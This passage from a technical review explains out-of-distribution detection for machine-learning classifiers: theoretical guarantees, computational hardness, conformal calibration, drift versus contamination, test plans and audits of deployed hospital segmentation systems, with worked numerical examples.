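With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, the error is at most 6.8% and the rejection rate at most 3.4%. With 10,000 of each, the limits are 57% and 29%, which are nearly useless. Some of this need for data is unavoidable, because for some classes no algorithm can do better than an error of order √(d/n), however many unlabelled inputs it has. Halving the error then takes four times as many labelled examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary classification without label noise.

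The rejection rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If 40% of test inputs come from a source that doesn't overlap with P and the rest come from P, the distance is 0.4. In the million-example case, the system then rejects at most 43.4% of test inputs.

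These guarantees assume that the correct rule belongs to the chosen class and stays the same in use, so they suit covariate shift better than new classes. No rule for telling zeros from ones gives a cat a correct label, so the theorem does not promise that the system will reject cats. In one experiment, though, a version of Rejectron trained on lower-case letters rejected mostly capitals when given a mixture of both. Label noise also weakens the guarantee. If even the best rule is wrong on a share η of inputs, errors and rejections can be of order √η, which is 10% when η is 1%.

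Unlabelled inputs also can't help when normal and OOD inputs look the same. Qian (2026) proves in *Removable Defects* that if the information a detector receives about the inputs doesn't distinguish a safe group from a dangerous one, the detector accepts the same share of both, even if the builder chose it after seeing the test distribution. For example, a builder who knows that 40% of the circles are capital Os still can't tell which ones they are.

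### The computing cost of abstaining

Step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the rule with the fewest mistakes on an artificial dataset, which can be intractable even for simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that it is enough to solve an easier problem called reliable learning, which is to find a rule that has almost no false positives and misses as few positives as possible. They prove that the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues is achievable in polynomial time exactly when reliable learning is.

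Their algorithm trains a classifier and then looks for rules that separate training inputs from test inputs. It searches separately among the inputs the classifier labels "yes" and those it labels "no". This split is necessary. Suppose the rules are lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points u and −u, and the test inputs also include v and −v. The system should reject v and −v, because the labels of u and −u don't determine the labels of v and −v. But every line through the origin puts u and −u on opposite sides, so no line can separate u and −u from v and −v. Once the classifier has put u and v in one group and −u and −v in another, a line can separate u from v in the first group and −u from −v in the second.

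This result gives evidence that detection can take more computing time than classification. A conjunction, such as "x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>4</sub> and x<sub>9</sub>", is easy to learn from labelled examples when P and Q are the same. Learning conjunctions efficiently with the guarantee against arbitrary Q would also give an efficient way to learn rules that join many conjunctions with "or", which was a long-standing open problem when Kalai and Kanade wrote. Parity rules can still be learned with this guarantee, although no efficient algorithm was known for learning them from noisy labels.

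### Certifying a whole test set

A less demanding system can accept or reject the test set as a whole. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023), the algorithm either rejects the test set or outputs a classifier with error at most ε on the test distribution. It must accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. Both guarantees hold with high probability, and the algorithm requires no assumptions about the test distribution.

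Checking whether two distributions match can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues instead check only what matters to the classifier. One method uses the training data to narrow down where the boundary can lie, then counts the test inputs in the remaining uncertain region. Another compares the averages of products of up to k features in the two distributions. If these averages match, the average squared difference between any two polynomials of low enough degree is about the same in both distributions, because that squared difference is also a polynomial. A polynomial that fits the training labels well then fits the test data well too, if polynomials can approximate the rules closely enough.

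If the training inputs are Gaussian with d features, certification for rules with a flat boundary takes at most d<sup>O(log 1/ε)</sup> time. If the boundary passes through the origin, the time is polynomial in d and 1/ε. But for monotone rules, where changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from "yes" to "no", certification takes 2<sup>Ω(d)</sup> time, while ordinary learning takes about 2<sup>√d</sup> when all inputs are equally likely. With 100 features, and ignoring the constants in the exponents, learning takes about a thousand steps and certification takes about 10<sup>30</sup>.

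These running times depend on knowing the training distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that when an algorithm must work for every training distribution, certifying whole test sets is as hard as deciding input by input. Both tasks are then believed to be intractable even for rules with a flat boundary.

Early certification algorithms could also reject an entire test set because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms that tolerate moderate shifts, and others that efficiently reject individual inputs. But tolerance weakens the guarantee. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), tolerating a shift of size θ raises the error limit by 4√θ, which is 40 percentage points for a shift of 0.01.

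A builder might prefer an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the new data, whether high or low. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) shows that, without restrictions on the shift, estimating this accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor for the new data. Suppose a method could estimate the accuracy of any two-label classifier from unlabelled test inputs. The builder could reverse the classifier's answers on a group of inputs and check whether the estimate rose. If the group made up 10% of the inputs and reversing its answers raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the new answers would be right for 80% of the group. Repeating this for smaller and smaller groups would reveal the best label everywhere. Unlabelled inputs alone can't provide this information, so any such estimate depends on an assumption about how the data changed.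 Testable learning avoids this problem because it may reject the test set.

### Testing many inputs together

Judging a batch is easier than judging one input because random variation in the scores averages out. Suppose a detector's score has a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs score half a point lower on average. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector catches 13% of single OOD inputs. The average score of n independent inputs has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the same half-point difference equals 2.5 standard deviations when n is 25, and 5 when n is 100. The detector then catches 80% of OOD batches of 25 and over 99.9% of OOD batches of 100.

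This assumes each batch is entirely ID or entirely OOD, which Kirichenko and colleagues consider rare in practice. If only 10% of a batch of 100 is OOD, the average moves by a tenth as much, and the detection rate falls back to about 13%. Matching the power of a pure batch then takes 100 times as many inputs. An alarm also doesn't identify which inputs are OOD, so batch tests are better for detecting that a camera or a patient population has changed than for stopping a single bad input.

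Averaging can't reveal a shift that leaves the average score unchanged, so newer tests compare many quantities at once. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a density model built from sums and products of simple distributions. Each node in the model gives a likelihood for some subset of the features. Their test averages these likelihoods over a batch of T inputs and measures the distance from the averages that the model predicts. It raises an alarm when the distance exceeds

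√(tr(Σ)/T + (z/T) √(2 tr(Σ²))),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the node likelihoods, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The model's structure allows exact computation of Σ and the predicted averages, so the builder needs no extra normal data to set the threshold.

The table gives results for five datasets of tabular records, where the OOD inputs came from classes the model had not trained on.

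| Batch size | OOD batches detected | OOD batches detected, overall likelihood only | False alarms on real ID batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% | 7% |
| 100 | 99% | 54% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 77% | 18% |

The new test is no better than guessing on single inputs but very good on batches of 100. But false alarms rise with batch size, because the model is slightly wrong about the ID data and a large enough batch reveals its errors. Bhumika K and colleagues found that 82% of normal batches caused a false alarm when each batch contained 1,000 full-resolution handwritten digits. A larger batch therefore helps only while the OOD shift is large compared with the model's errors.

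### Knowledge from pretraining

Vision-language models such as CLIP provide information that the builder never collected. CLIP turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), and a class name c into a list u<sub>c</sub> of the same length. Its training brings the lists for an image and its matching text close together. A common detector, maximum concept matching, uses the score

S(x) = max<sub>c</sub> cos(u<sub>c</sub>, f(x)) / τ,

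where cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction and τ is a constant. The builder needs only the names of the known classes. Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks had no reason to learn how dogs differ from cats, but a model that trained on captions about both animals did.

The detector depends on the class names as well as the images. If a system keeps adding classes and compares each image with every class name, the highest similarity score can rise but never fall. Sekeh and Wisell prove that the share of OOD images the system accepts for each earlier set of classes therefore never falls as classes are added. Names of things outside the known classes can have the opposite effect, because a close match with "wolf" is evidence against "dog". These names work much like example outliers, and they help only if they include something similar to the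 OOD inputs that arrive.

Pretraining also changes what a test on "unseen" classes measures. A dog is OOD for a classifier of cats and trucks even if the pretraining data contained a million dogs, because the definition depends only on the classifier's ID distribution. But in that case the test measures how well the detector uses existing knowledge about dogs, not how well it would recognise something new to the whole system. Removing the exact test images from the training data doesn't change this. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from their web photographs, but other pictures of the same kinds of object could have remained.

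This may not matter for a shop's product scanner, because most of the unfamiliar objects it receives will be common things that the pretraining data included. It matters much more for a nature app that should recognise an uncatalogued species, or for a hospital that wants a warning about a new disease. A benchmark of well-photographed animals is weak evidence for either use. Testing on species or diseases first described after the pretraining data was collected would give better evidence.

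## How should a detector be specified, calibrated and tested?

A builder should decide what the detector is for before choosing a score. The specification should state which shifts the detector must catch and which it must ignore, how many false alarms its users can handle, and what the system does with a rejected input. For example, a nature app might have to catch new species but ignore new phone cameras, and send rejected photographs to an expert who can look at 50 a day. If the app receives 10,000 photographs a day, the detector's false-alarm rate has to stay below 0.5%.

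*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists deferring, halting and switching to a fallback controller as possible responses to an alarm. It warns that false alarms can cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the detector. The builder also has to decide which performance measure matters most. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), some detectors were good at ranking abnormal inputs above normal ones but slow to cross their alarm thresholds.

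Some shifts can be caught without a learned detector. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) considers a vehicle component meant for use only in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope use happens outside Germany, and a location check catches 99% of those cases, the check alone catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use.

### Unfamiliar inputs or likely mistakes

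Many builders want a detector mainly to stop wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that these builders should test how well the detector catches errors, whatever distribution the inputs come from. They simulated a perfect OOD detector on 27 OOD datasets with two networks. When the OOD inputs belonged to new classes, the perfect detector still missed over 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because the classifier also mislabels ID inputs. With altered images of known classes, it missed more errors and rejected many correct answers.

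A perfect OOD detector misses a much larger share of a classifier's errors when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs come from new classes and that the classifier mislabels 5% of the other 9,900. It then makes 595 errors (495 + 100), and the detector catches only the 100 on new classes, or 17%.

The classic rule for rejecting likely errors comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a mistake costs m and a rejection costs r, the system should reject x when

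m × (1 − max<sub>y</sub> p(y | x)) > r.

If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a rejection, the system should reject any input with more than a 5% chance of a wrong label. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule when some inputs are OOD. Let π be the share of OOD inputs and c the cost of accepting one, and let r now be the cost of rejecting an ID input. In this notation, the system should reject x when

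m × (1 − max<sub>y</sub> p(y | x)) + c × π p<sub>out</sub>(x) / ((1 − π) p<sub>in</sub>(x)) > r.

Setting c to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting m to zero gives a detector based only on the ratio of the two densities. Suppose r is 1, m and c are both 20, and 1% of inputs are OOD. If the classifier is 99% sure of a label, the first term is 0.2. The system should still reject the input if its density under the OOD distribution is more than about four times its density under the ID distribution.

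*SCOD* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can learn this combined task from ID data alone, as Fang and colleagues proved for detection.

A practical substitute is to use two scores with separate thresholds. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if both an OOD score and the classifier's confidence are high enough. They measure the result with an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding the best OOD score to softmax raised F1 from 57.0 to 59.2 on far-OOD data, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 on near-OOD data. Even these gains are overestimates, because F1 is computed with the pair of thresholds that works best on the test data, so adding a score can never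 lower it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and that the false-alarm rate is 5%, which gives 495 false alarms. Even if the detector catches 95 of the 100 OOD inputs, rather than the 40 in the earlier example, only 16% of its 590 alarms are correct. Catching all 100 would raise this share only to 17%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while still catching 95 would raise it to 49%. When OOD inputs are rare, the builder should therefore usually reduce false alarms first.

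Repeated tests make the problem worse. If a monitor tests 20 independent features every day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 64% of days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found that the population stability index, a common measure of drift, caused frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 samples.

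### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate on ID data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how it works with any score. If higher scores mean "more normal", the steps are:

1. Train the detector on one part of the normal data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Score n other normal inputs, which form the calibration set.
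3. For a new input x, count the calibration inputs that score no higher than x, and compute u(x) = (1 + count)/(n + 1).
4. Reject x if u(x) is at most α, the target false-alarm rate.

With 999 calibration inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector rejects a new input x if at most 49 of the calibration inputs score as low as x. If x is normal, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50. This holds for any score, good or bad, but the calibration inputs and the new normal inputs must come from the same distribution.

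The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. The true false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images each, and the spread closely matched this distribution. For a target of 5%, one builder in 20 will have a true rate above 9% with 99 calibration inputs, or above 6.2% with 999.

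A stricter cut-off protects against an unlucky calibration set. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives an algorithm that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, lowering the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.039 keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 5% with at least 95% probability.

Calibration can also limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes the values of u for a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest value is at most qk/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share q of the rejected inputs are normal, even though all the values depend on the same calibration set. This condition is hard to meet when OOD inputs are rare. To reject 100 of 10,000 inputs with q = 10%, the detector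 must give all 100 a value of at most 0.001. With 999 calibration inputs, each of the 100 must therefore score lower than every calibration input.

None of these guarantees covers how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. A detector that assigns random scores passes conformal calibration, and with a 5% target it rejects 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* points out that a builder can measure a detector's false-alarm rate but not its absolute detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of unknown inputs.

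Outliers hidden in the calibration set can lower the detection rate further. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration inputs are outliers with very low scores. They take up 20 of the lowest places, so the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to about 3% and the detector catches fewer OOD inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination often has this effect in practice.

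### When drift and contamination look the same

The conformal guarantee no longer holds once the normal data change. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) calibrated detectors on training data for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on normal test data averaged 19.4% across 96 experimental settings.

Letting a detector update itself from unlabelled inputs can make it worse. One type of detector stores the most suspicious inputs as examples of outliers. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored "outliers" were soon normal inputs, and the detector's AUROC fell by 0.163 on average.

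Balachandran also proves a limit on every method that recalibrates without labels. Suppose that the false-alarm rate must stay at or below 10%, and that 1,450 of 10,000 new inputs have scores that used to belong to the most suspicious 10% of normal inputs. There are two possible explanations:

- Harmless drift: all 10,000 inputs are normal, but unusual-looking ones have become more common.
- Contamination: the normal data have not changed. Of 9,500 normal inputs, 950 have suspicious scores as usual. The other 500 inputs are outliers whose scores follow the same distribution as those 950.

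The unlabelled scores look the same in both cases, so the method must choose its threshold in the same way. If the cause is drift, every alarm is false, so the method may flag at most 1,000 of the 1,450 suspicious inputs. If the cause is contamination, the same threshold catches only 1,000/1,450, or 69%, of the outliers. Someone with labels could flag all 1,450 inputs under contamination, because the 950 false alarms would be exactly 10% of the normal inputs.

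In general, a method that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α under drift can't guarantee to catch more than a share

α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the outliers when they make up a share π of the inputs. For α = 10%, this limit is 92% when 1% of inputs are outliers and 53% when 10% are. The limit describes the worst case, in which the outliers look exactly like unusual normal inputs. A method can do better on outliers that are easier to recognise.

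Balachandran's own method, CDC, keeps the false-alarm guarantee but detects fewer OOD inputs. It estimates an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs, then flags few enough inputs that the false-alarm rate would meet the target even if every flagged input were normal. If the target is 10% and the upper limit is 5%, at least 95% of inputs are normal, so CDC may flag at most 9.5% of all inputs. A margin for sampling error lowers the 9.5% cap further.

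In 1,695 test runs with noticeable drift, CDC had an average false-alarm rate of 4.2% against a target of 10%. In the median run, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a detector calibrated on known normal test data. The theorem doesn't explain all of this loss, because the test outliers were not the worst case and part of the loss comes from the safety margin. The guarantee requires the estimated upper limit to be correct, which depends on a condition that nobody can check without labels. A builder can avoid that condition by fixing a maximum share of OOD inputs in advance, but the guarantee then depends on that maximum being correct.

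### A test plan

Since calibration doesn't measure detection, the builder also needs tests with OOD inputs.

- Hold out whole kinds of shift. A builder who develops a detector using blurred and noisy images should also test it on something different, such as images from a new sensor. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* recommends held-out families of anomalies, because later detectors can overfit a public test suite.
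- Include near-OOD inputs from the intended application, and check by hand that they do not belong to known classes. The small near-OOD gain that Li, Sha and colleagues found would be easy to miss in an average dominated by far-OOD data.
- Choose thresholds without using the test outliers. When Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and tested on handwritten digits, F1 was 26.0. Choosing the thresholds on the digits themselves raised it to 31.9, a gain that no builder could count on in use.
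- Report each shift separately. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) found that the ranking of methods for rejecting both errors and OOD inputs changed with the source of the OOD data, its share of the inputs and the costs of mistakes.
- Keep checking with labels after deployment. In robot simulations, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged 94% of failing episodes when it recalibrated only on known successes. When it recalibrated after every episode, it flagged only 29%.

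Labelled checks should include accepted inputs, because reviewing only the alarms can't reveal which OOD inputs the detector missed. In the base-rate example, the detector accepts 9,410 inputs, of which five are OOD. A random check of 500 accepted inputs would miss all five about three times in four, so the builder should also check the accepted inputs closest to the threshold.

Labels can arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (2026) lists delays of hours to weeks for deployed hospital systems. Until the labels arrive, staff can watch for missing data and for changes in the distribution of scores or the frequency of alerts. But by Balachandran's argument, a change in the scores doesn't show whether its cause is harmless.

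If an explanation method uses the detector, the builder should also test how much the explanations depend on it. One way is to explain the same few hundred decisions with thresholds that accept 90%, 95% and 99% of ID inputs, then again with a different detector of similar accuracy, and report how often the most important feature changes. Changes are likely, since one wrongly accepted input was enough to change the explanation in the model with two features that always agree.

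The test can also expose faulty software. If the program reports a smaller sufficient reason when a looser threshold lets the same detector accept more inputs, it did not find the smallest reason at the stricter threshold.

### Checks on deployed hospital systems

Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six detectors on a model that a Texas cancer centre had deployed to outline livers in CT scans. They ran the detectors on past scans from routine care rather than in live use, and doctors and a researcher judged which outlines would need major edits.

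The best detector measured how closely the outlines from five versions of the model agreed. On 400 scans from the centre's own database, it caught all 13 failures and raised about 46 false alarms, so about 22% of its alarms were genuine. The softmax score caught seven of the 13. On 100 scans from outside institutions, the best detector caught all five failures, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 23%.

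These are good results, but 13 failures are too few to establish a detection rate near 100%. A detector that catches 80% of failures would catch all 13 about one time in 18. The thresholds came from another 400 scans that a radiologist had labelled, including 52 failures. Bennett and colleagues warn that staff may have to collect new failures and reset the thresholds whenever the model changes.

*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) describes how Imperial College Healthcare, a London hospital trust, audited staff edits to AI-drawn organ outlines in clinical use for 1,255 patients. The edits serve as labels, and the audit identified unusual cases and trends without a separate OOD detector. Staff edited less after an initial period, which could mean that the outlines improved or that staff became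 less careful. The paper lists complacency among the risks of such systems. A hospital that uses edits as labels therefore needs some independent review of the outlines that staff left unchanged.
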